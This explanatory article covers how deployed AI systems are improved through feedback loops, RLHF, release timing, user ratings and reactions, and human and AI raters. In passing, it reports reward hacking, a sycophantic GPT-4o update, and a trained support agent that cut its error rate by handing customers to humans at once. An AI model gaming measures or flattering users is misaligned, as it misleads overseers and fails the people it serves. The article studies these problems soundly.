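# How human feedback and supervision improve deployed AI systems, and what limits the speed

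## How a deployed AI system is improved, and how the speed is measured

Companies keep changing their AI systems after launch. As people use a system, it makes errors, and a person or another program notices and judges them. Engineers then change the system, test the change and release a new version. This cycle is the *improvement loop*. Chatbots, coding assistants, robots and driverless cars all go through it, and people supply much of the material, such as ratings, complaints, corrections, or whether a job got done. The pace varies a lot. One coding assistant gets a retrained model in about five hours, while ChatGPT's GPT-4o model received five major updates in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

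### One refund chat, from the mistake to the next version

In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a chat from the support system they built for Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, to show how they find errors. The support agent is a language model that can look up orders and arrange refunds. On 1 August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote to it about desserts they had paid for in an order that never went through. The agent looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier. When the customer pointed this out, the agent accepted the correction, but the order card below its message still showed the old order. The customer tapped "confirm" anyway, and the chat ended in a transfer to a human, with the dessert order still unchecked.

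A *judge model* (an AI model that scores or compares outputs, here one from outside the company) screens finished conversations and ranks them by how suspicious they look, so detection does not depend on a complaint. In a separate step, the judge writes up what the customer wanted, what the agent did and which company rule applied, and an independent reviewer, also a model, challenges the write-up. A case counts as an error only if it has one identifiable wrong turn and complete evidence. The dessert chat met that standard after 18.5 minutes of inspection. Another refund chat from the same day looked just as bad, with a frustrated customer and the wrong merchant on the card, but the agent had no order number, and the rules allowed it only to ask the customer to pick the order. The first review rejected the analysis and a second one cleared the agent, after 26 minutes in all. Frustration and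 long chats are easy to detect, but they do not distinguish these two cases.

Once an error is confirmed, someone has to determine whether the model or the software around it was at fault. In the dessert chat, the order-lookup tool had also returned the old order, so the software may be partly at fault, and teaching the model to work around a broken tool would not be an improvement. Jiang and colleagues do not say what they decided in this case. When the fault is the model's, they cut the conversation at the first wrong decision, and another AI model writes the smallest correction that the agent could have made with the information it had at that moment. A separate check accepts or rejects the correction. Training then uses two copies of the agent. Only the first sees the diagnosis and the correction, and the second learns to choose its words as the first would. The fifth update needed only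 280 such corrections. Training produces a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that engineers can test and release.

The Keeta team tests each checkpoint in 559 simulated conversations, with an artificial customer and order system. The score is the average of the share of cases that the agent handles correctly and the share without a confirmed error. The error rate alone can be misleading. In one experiment, a model trained with a different method had an error rate of 1.88%, slightly lower than the 1.97% of the version that the company released, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. It handed customers to a human in its first message, which left it few decisions to get wrong.

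A checkpoint that scores at least as well as its predecessor moves to an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen real users get the new version while others keep the old one. Keeta instead compares the new version with GPT-5.4, the commercial model it wants to replace. A person then approves the release. Many companies use a *staged release*, which starts with a small share of users and widens if nothing goes wrong, and they can do a *rollback*, a return to the earlier version. OpenAI describes much the same order for ChatGPT: automatic tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety checks, a small A/B test, and then release to everyone.

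The model version that mishandled the dessert order was in use until 11 August, when the next version replaced it. If the chat contributed to that update, the correction arrived ten days after the mistake, and the inspection took less than twenty minutes of that time.

Keeta relies on a judge model partly because most customers never rate a chat. Other loops use other signals. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a star rating. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement the company infers from behaviour. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's character chatbots, uses whether a person writes again within ten minutes. An *outcome label* records only whether an attempt succeeded or failed, which *Learning on the Job* (2026) treats as a single bit. Everyday equivalents are a customer confirming that the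 problem is solved, a later check passing, or a reviewer signing off. For a robot, the attempt is an *episode*, which runs from the start of a task to success or failure. Robots and driverless cars also produce *interventions*, moments when a person takes over from the machine or corrects it while it works.

### How training changes a model

Keeta's way of retraining is recent. The better-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes after pretraining, which teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about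 the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the first, supervised step, a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.

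In the second step the contractors compared answers instead of writing them. The model produced several answers to one prompt, people ranked them, and a separate model learned to predict the ranking. This is the *reward model*, and it gives any answer a single number. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the link between those numbers and human choices as

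P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted odds fit the choices that people actually made.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model gives the answer a score called the *reward*, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing words (or, in a robot, movements) in a given situation. The reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors, so no person reads them. This reduces the cost, but it also means training can find answers that raise the reward without doing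 what the designers wanted it to measure, which is called *reward hacking*. A related fault is *sycophancy*, where a chatbot pleases or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with this recipe, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's book lists it alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward comes from checking the answer rather than from a prediction of what people will prefer. OpenAI combines several rewards for ChatGPT, including rewards for correctness, safety and user approval.

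### The first loops, 2022 and 2023

The practice of improving a model in regular batches comes from the early systems. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the second and third steps can repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons of the current best model's answers each time, although most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through the first step. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, did repeat the steps. For about five weeks in the last phase of their project, they updated the reward model and the assistant roughly once a week and gave the new assistant to paid workers, whose choices they used in the next round.

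Bai and colleagues also tested whether the fresh data helped because it was newer or only because there was more of it. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons, nearly all from the earliest assistant, and another on the same number, a third from the earliest assistant and the rest from two later stages. Workers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence that newer data helps, though Bai and colleagues note that the workers probably got better at the job as the project went on, so the later comparisons may have been more careful as well as more recent.

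Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 on a website where adults in the United States could chat with it and mark any message with a thumb up or down. A thumb down opened a menu of reasons (off topic, incorrect, rude, spam, other), and the bot might then ask what it should have done better. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) say in a footnote to the title of *BlenderBot 3* that training happens "in successive large batches", so the bot did not learn while it talked. Later systems have mostly done the same. One reason to judge feedback before training on it is that some of the public are trolls. In a benchmark where half the users gave the system bad data, ordinary training ended with an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when all users were well-meaning. Filters that tracked each user's record as well as each message reduced the 31% to 12%.

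The weekly collection of human feedback had grown by 2023, when Meta gathered over a million human comparisons this way for *Llama 2* and trained five successive chat versions on them. The team collected new comparisons before each round because the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the chat model improves and its answers stop resembling those the reward model learned from.

### Latency and release interval

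The speed of improvement can mean at least three things, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. *Latency* is the time from an error's first appearance until users have a working correction. The *release interval* is the time between successive improved versions. The *gain per version* is how much better each release is than the one before.

An invented example shows how latency differs from the release interval. Suppose that collecting a batch of errors takes one day, labelling it four, training one, testing two and release one. Latency is the sum of the stages, so an error in the batch is corrected after nine days. A team that finishes each round before starting the next also releases a version every nine days, but its labellers are idle from day 6 on. If they instead get a second batch on day 6 and a third on day 10, new versions come out at the end of days 9, 13 and 17.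 Latency is still nine days, but the release interval has dropped to four, the length of the slowest stage. Faster training or testing would not shorten it further.

Correcting an error takes nine days at best, when the error appears just as collection begins. An error that first appears on day 2 misses the first batch. With overlapping stages, the next collection starts on day 5 and the correction arrives at the end of day 13, twelve days after the error appeared. Without overlap, the next collection would start on day 10 and the correction would take seventeen days. Overlap therefore shortens the delay for errors that miss the start of a collection, although each batch still takes nine days.

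Because the stages overlap, the labels are out of date by the fourth batch. The team collects this batch on day 13, while users still have the first new version. By the time labelling ends on day 17, the second and third versions are finished, and training on day 18 starts from the third. The labels therefore describe the mistakes of a model two versions older than the one being trained. Some of those mistakes are already gone, and the batch doesn't include any new ones that the second and third versions introduced. Data produced by the version being trained is called *on-policy data*, and a team that overlaps its stages gets less of it.

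Nie and colleagues measured a loss of this kind at Meta. They trained the same checkpoint twice, once with prompts from the latest model's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained with the newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement (how much people use the chatbot, among those who use it at all) and 1.6% higher on breadth (how regularly people use it). This was a single test on a product built to hold people's attention, so the size of the effect may differ for other products, such as a coding assistant.

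Their reward models also became less accurate on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of comparisons from its newest batch, but in only 57.2% of those from October. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting live, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Changes in the product could explain part of the drop, since the conversations changed along with the model.

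Old data can still be useful, though. The third version of Llama 2's chat model trained only on answers from the second and got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then included the best answers from all earlier versions, which addressed the problem.

### Gain per version

Releasing new versions often does little good if they are no better than the old ones. At Meta, Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight versions they released between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. Version 11 raised depth of engagement by 18.2%. Version 12 lowered it by 2.9%, although in 70.7% of comparisons the reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers above those of the previous version, well above the usual 50 to 65%. The team concluded that it had pushed training past the point where the reward model was reliable.

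The Keeta versions show that gains can be uneven and can depend heavily on how they are measured. The error rates come from the simulated conversations. The satisfaction column gives the gap between each version and GPT-5.4 among real customers in the same weeks.

| Version | In service from (2026) | Days since previous version | Confirmed error rate | Satisfaction gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
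| V0 | 30 July | – | 6.42% | −4.57 |
| V1 | 11 August | 12 | 4.35% | −8.02 |
| V2 | 18 August | 7 | 4.72% | −4.87 |
| V3 | 27 August | 9 | 4.47% | −3.13 |
| V4 | 10 September | 14 | 4.11% | +0.34 |
| V5 | 5 October | 25 | 1.97% | +1.73 |

Nearly all of the fall in errors came from the first and last updates. The changes between V1 and V4 amount to a couple of the 559 test conversations in either direction, and Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error for them. V1 cut the error rate by a third but trailed further behind in customer ratings than V0 had. Ratings were sparse in those weeks, so that may be chance, and the small leads of V4 and V5 are best read as a tie for the same reason. The engineers also fixed faults in the surrounding software between versions, so the trend is not due to the model alone.

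Release dates and test scores are easier to record than latency, because measuring latency requires someone to trace an individual error or rule change to the version that addresses it. Jiang and colleagues designed their loop partly to shorten the time between a change in company policy and a tested update, but they have not yet measured that time.

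## What users' reactions reveal about errors in conversation

In a chat, the user is usually the first person who can notice a mistake, and their reaction can reach the company within seconds. Some reactions are explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down. Many more are implicit, as when the user corrects the answer, rephrases the question, says thanks, changes the subject or leaves. Before a reaction can improve the system, someone has to work out which answer prompted it and what it means.

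### Ratings, and the people who give them

Clicking a thumb icon records a vote on one answer and often opens a short form with preset complaints and a text box. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. In the other 32, the buttons were sometimes hard to find, for example appearing only when the user hovered over the answer. Some products had the buttons on the web but not in their mobile version. Most products asked for complaints more readily than for praise. The preset complaints covered accuracy and tone, but only sometimes bias or harmful content, so companies may receive fewer reports of those problems.

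The team, which included eBay staff, also asked 24 eBay experts to assess existing feedback tools and 13 eBay users to try a prototype. The users readily used the thumb buttons to rate an unhelpful answer. When the imagined problem was more serious, some searched the menus for a way to report it instead, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. They also disagreed about whether a thumb below an answer rated that answer or the whole feature, and an engineer cannot tell from the vote alone which one a user meant. Interviews like these are good at exposing confusion, but they cannot show whether a clearer form would bring in more feedback from real customers.

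Few users rate the answers they get. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding chat inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and only 2% of conversations had any rating. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation, since rating an answer interrupts the developers' work.

A product with millions of users can still collect plenty of ratings at that rate. It is harder to correct for the differences between users who leave ratings and users who don't. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 chats and satisfies the user in 800 of them. If one in ten dissatisfied users leaves a rating, and one in a hundred satisfied users does, the company receives 20 thumbs down and 8 thumbs up. Its approval rate is 29%, although 80% of users were satisfied, and collecting ratings from ten times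 as many chats would not change either figure.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public set of AI answers that already had quality scores. The plain average of the simulated ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong the bias was. Their correction sorts chats by topic and weights each topic by its share of all chats instead of its share of ratings. With a rough assumption about how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave ratings, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. Without that assumption it stayed at 22 to 33 points, because the same counts could come from a poor system or from a decent one whose satisfied users seldom leave ratings.

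*Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that users' ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude may over-represent both very good and very bad exchanges. Engineers can still use a thumbs-down to find a bad answer, because that does not require a representative sample. Using the ratings as a measure of quality or as a training reward is riskier. Thumbs data played a part in the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025.

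### From messages to labels

Users who never click a rating button often react in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. In 26.5%, the user tried again with feedback or clarification, and in 4.8% they repeated the request with nothing new. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback or clarification. Some of these users were only refining a vague request, so these figures don't measure the error rate, but they do show that messages contain much more feedback than ratings.

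In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extract such reactions by giving a language model the whole conversation and a description of five kinds of feedback. The model lists only the messages that fit one of these kinds and labels each with its kind.

| Kind of reaction | Example | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
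| Repeating or rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | The answer missed the request |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | What was wrong and what would be right |
| Pointing out an error only | "That is incorrect" | The user thinks something is wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The user has doubts, though the answer may be right |
| Praise or thanks | "Great, thanks" | The user seems satisfied |

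People can apply these labels fairly consistently. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, and two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact kind. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, did much worse. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

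Judging only the mood of a message is simpler. At Google, Nam and colleagues had a model rate the sentiment of each message a developer sent after the first. It found a positive or negative tone, nearly always negative, in about 8% of all turns, thirteen times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. The model at first mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the team added a step that separates pasted text from what the developer wrote. In a manual check, the model's sentiment label matched the human label 75% of the time. Even a correct label describes only the developer's impression, since a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

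A user's silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes an answer but does not copy it. If a company counts copying as success and everything else as failure, it will label that good answer as bad. Some answers also attract more reactions regardless of quality. For example, people copy a recipe more often than a one-word reply. Leaving is just as ambiguous, because the user may have what they came for or may have given up. The same problem affects the signal Meta uses for its character chatbots, which is whether a person writes again within ten minutes.

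What users do and what they write can complement each other as feedback. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training on what shoppers did improved an agent's recommendations, training on the corrections they typed improved its handling of their concerns, and training on both worked best.

### Permission to use the conversations

A company can learn only from the conversations its terms let it use. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six train on users' chats. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so. Anthropic had used chats only from people who opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it would start using chats from everyone who didn't opt out. These were the terms in 2025, and companies revise them often.

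According to *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, and the data include every turn before the rated message. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined had no notice explaining what data would be sent with a vote or who would read it. Where there was a notice, it usually appeared after the user had clicked the thumb, and in some products the vote had already been sent by then. Most of the 13 eBay users thought the record of their session would help engineers fix the problem. Only two mentioned that the company might also collect data they had not typed, such as their location or purchase history.

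Much of the public research relies on people who explicitly agreed to share their data in exchange for a service. WildChat's users, for example, let the researchers publish their conversations in return for free access to GPT models. Those users may differ from paying customers, just as people who rate responses differ from people who don't.

### Whether a complaint helps to repair the answer

Extracting users' complaints is useful only if the complaints help produce better answers, and early results were discouraging. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once using only the original question. On conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, a reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher in only 19% of pairs. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the share rose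 to 48%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. Real chats rarely come with a known right answer, so they planted errors of their own. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, many of them about programming, mathematics or logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways:

- It swapped a cause and its effect.
- It deleted an essential detail. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.
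- It replaced a name, number or software library with a similar but wrong one.
- It reversed a logical condition, such as "only if the user is an administrator".

This produced 2,000 damaged answers. For each one, Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint, like one a user might type on a phone, that explained the fix. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and found that 92% were now wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model with 8 billion weights, then each tried to improve every answer, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the error was gone. The team ran the same comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

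| Answers to repair | Model | Repaired without the complaint | Repaired with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The small model's results on planted errors differ between the main text, which gives the figures above, and the detailed breakdown, which gives 49.2% without the complaint and 80.8% with it. In both, the complaint added more than 30 percentage points. The large model found most of the errors without the complaint and gained about 9 points with it.

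Vaguer complaints helped less. If the complaint named the problem without giving the fix, the gain was about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one. A bare "wrong" added about 3 and 10 points, respectively. For answers with cause and effect swapped, the large model did slightly worse after a bare "wrong" than with no complaint.

The results from real conversations are much less certain. The team first had a model discard complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, which left about 48% of the complaints. The team then checked whether the new answer did what the user had asked for in the complaint. This gives an advantage to a model that has read the complaint, even when the user is mistaken. People who reviewed a sample of these verdicts agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for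 the planted errors. The planted errors are therefore the better evidence that complaints help, and the size of the benefit in real conversations is still unclear.

The team also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two new versions of each answer was better, without showing it the complaint. The informative pairs are those where only the version written with the complaint fixed the error. In 205 such pairs that the large model wrote for planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer 54.6% of the time and the unrepaired one 39.0%, and called the rest ties. In 215 pairs from real conversations, it chose the unrepaired answer 62.8% of the time. Some of those choices may have been right, since people agreed poorly on which real answers had been repaired.

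One likely reason is that a model has trouble judging an error it could not have found itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's answers. It picked the repaired version in 87.7% of pairs when it could fix the same error without help, but in 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. Style also seems to matter, because the models made more changes to tone and layout without a complaint, and the judge tended to reward those changes.

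If a company uses such a judge to choose its training data, it could throw out the corrections its model most needs. Showing the judge the user's complaint should reduce this risk, as the increase from 19% to 48% in Liu and colleagues' study suggests.

### Training on real conversations

These experiments only rewrote individual answers. Improving the next version for everyone requires using the corrections to change the model's weights. Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the answers that users had objected to. Training on each pair of original and rewritten answers then made the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

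On held-out WildChat requests, an AI judge preferred the untrained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. Training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0%. Most of that gain did not depend on users' complaints, since training on rewrites the model made without seeing them still raised the figure to 46.3%. The complaints added about 6 points, and perhaps somewhat more if this judge undervalued real corrections, as the one in the planted-error study did.

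Users give bad advice, contradict their earlier requests and ask for harmful things, so Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor rewrites. Training with this filter raised the score on the same test by more than 20 points, compared with only 2.5 without it.

Developers need to interpret praise as carefully as complaints. Liu and colleagues found users thanking a model for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training a model to repeat every praised answer would teach it to comply with such requests from other users.

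A newer method needs no rewritten answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model was to write each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. Once the model has read the complaint, "YES" is still a likely answer but the extra words are not. The training signal for each word is

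A = log( P(word | conversation and next message) / P(word | conversation) ).

If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 40% to 10%, A is about −1.4 and training makes the word less likely. A positive value makes it more likely. If the user moves on to an unrelated question, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training changes almost nothing. Keeta's training works on a similar principle, but its model learns from a checked diagnosis instead of the customer's raw words.

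Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations in which users had shown some dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points in helpfulness but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less, and its score on the hard questions fell slightly. The answers in these chats came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. Training each model on reactions to its own answers might work better. The method also cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to manipulate the model.

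### Learning from reactions every night

The experiments above each trained a model once on a fixed set of conversations. In a deployed loop, each version's behaviour shapes the reactions that train the next one, so small misreadings can build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with 127 "lives" lasting from 14 days to a year. In each life, a small language model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The updated model then did the next day's tasks.

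Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a customer asks for. A regular test on 50 other shopping tasks scored the model from 0 to 100. The model, which has 0.6 billion weights, started at about 13.

Kongsilp varied the judge that chose the lessons. One judge had access to the true outcome, which a deployed system usually would not have. In other lives, the model judged its own work, with or without the customer's words. Another judge was a fixed rule that received the kind of reaction the simulated customer had meant to give, so it never misread one. The last was a separate model that received the customer's request and reaction, but not the result. Kongsilp built three versions of this last judge and did not train any of them further during a life. The first was used with customers who spoke plainly, and the other two with more realistic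 customers, who could be vague or polite about failures.

| Who chose the lessons | Customers | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model itself, with the customer's words | Plain | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| The customer's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 | 23.1 |
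| The true outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 | 25.3 |

The model judged against the true outcome reached 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves improved almost as fast but then got worse. In five runs of a year each, the self-judging model that also received the customer's feedback peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

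The second version of the reader sometimes mistook a customer's politeness for success, and this did lasting damage. Three of its five lives fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of them, a customer had asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader scored the reaction 100 out of 100, and the failed attempt became a lesson. There were only a handful of lessons that night, so one to three such mistakes were enough to make a life collapse. The model was mainly learning to complete a purchase at all, so in a collapsed life it stopped buying.

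Kongsilp's third version ignores any reaction that isn't a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances compared with the second version's 70%. Four of its five lives stood at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of lives that learned from the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after it misread a single give-up on the first night.

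Those four lives then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were still successes. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty for the lives that learned from the true outcome. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but some lives with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for the two weeks they lasted. Kongsilp does not settle the cause.

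Across 97 of the two-week lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer comparison, since all lives began at the same level. Seven of the 20 lives with a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

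A commercial chatbot would probably not produce the same numbers. The models were tiny by current standards, Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and most conditions had only three to five lives. The third reader's guidelines also contained an example almost identical to the give-up that the second had misread. Only the lives that learned without the true outcome had second attempts at failed tasks, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Each new version also went into use regardless of its exam score. A company that releases a checkpoint only if it passes tests would almost certainly have rejected one that had stopped buying anything, but a slow decline like that of the third reader's lives would be harder to catch.

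### What the user can see

In WebShop, the simulated customers always knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp then moved the third reader to a customer-service test in which customers did not always know whether their request had been handled correctly. The model handled airline and retail requests from customers played by Gemini 3 Flash, and it succeeded if the company's database ended up in the right state. The customers could see only the conversation, so they often sincerely thanked the model after it had charged the wrong card or missed a detail.

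The reader interpreted these thanks correctly, but the conversations it accepted still made bad lessons. It accepted 232 for the larger model, which has 1.7 billion weights, and only 47 of them had succeeded. In the other 80%, customers had thanked the agent even though it had failed. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks the model completed fell from 23% to 4%, and on airline tasks it fell from 25% to 2%. Models that learned from the true outcome improved on airline tasks from 28% to 35%, but their overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline requests, and they got worse at other tasks. With three lives per condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance, but the gap on airline tasks is large and appeared in every life.

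Users can report only the errors they can see. Interpreting their reactions better can separate politeness from approval, but it cannot recover something the customer never knew. The same limit applies outside simulations. In Keeta's dessert chat, the customer knew which order they meant and could object at once. A developer knows that something is wrong when a program fails to build, but may thank the assistant for a program that runs and gives slightly wrong results. Several eBay users told Frik and colleagues that they would not know whether an AI answer had broken copyright or privacy law, so a "legal issue" button would collect few reliable reports from them.

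Users' reactions make errors in conversation easy to detect when the errors concern the user's own wishes, such as tone, format, length or a misunderstood request. The user is the best judge of these errors, and the evidence arrives in the next message. A complaint about a factual mistake is most valuable when the user knows the subject or can test the answer. Hidden errors sometimes surface later, when a customer returns a product or cancels a booking. Kongsilp proposes learning from such actions because people do not return things out of politeness. This feedback is slower, since correction cannot begin until the customer discovers the mistake.

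## Judging outputs with paid raters, experts and AI judges

Companies pay people to look for errors that users miss. A paid rater has time to check a claim against its sources, and a doctor can spot bad medical advice that a patient would have accepted. Companies use these verdicts to train the system and to check whether a new version is better than the old one. This takes much longer than clicking a thumb icon, so judging can easily become the slowest stage of the feedback loop.

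### Which outputs people judge

People can read only a tiny share of what a popular system produces. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it wastes most of the raters' time when the problem is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message, and the model might have answered it well.

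Another option is to send raters only flagged outputs. OpenAI uses reasoning models to read users' reactions and pick out conversations where ChatGPT may have done something wrong, including some where the user did not realise it. Raters find more errors per hour this way, but many of the flagged outputs are false alarms when the error is rare. Flagged outputs also don't show the overall error rate, and raters never see the errors that the flagging misses.

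A company can also send people the cases where an AI rater is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of human raters.

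The 62% cut-off sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. On those sentences the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, while people judging every sentence reached only 80.6%. The team chose the cut-off because it worked best on this same set, so the gain on new sentences may be slightly smaller.

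*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with harder and more varied questions, had much less success. It combined GPT-5-mini with human raters on questions about topics including science, long documents and deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so picking the better answer every time would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence didn't show which questions people could help with.

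### The guide and the verdict

Raters need a written guide, or each will apply a different standard. OpenAI's guides for sensitive conversations, which it calls "taxonomies", describe the features of such conversations and what good and bad responses look like. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. A guide also has to cover awkward cases. Jain and colleagues let raters mark a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source, or say that they could not assess it. Their accuracy figures count "can't assess" as a wrong answer by the rater, and every other label except "accurate" as inaccurate.

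Rewriting the labeling guide can change the measured error rate even if the model stays the same. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its current ones, partly for this reason. A team that revises its guide mid-project may have to relabel old outputs before it can tell whether a new version of the model is better.

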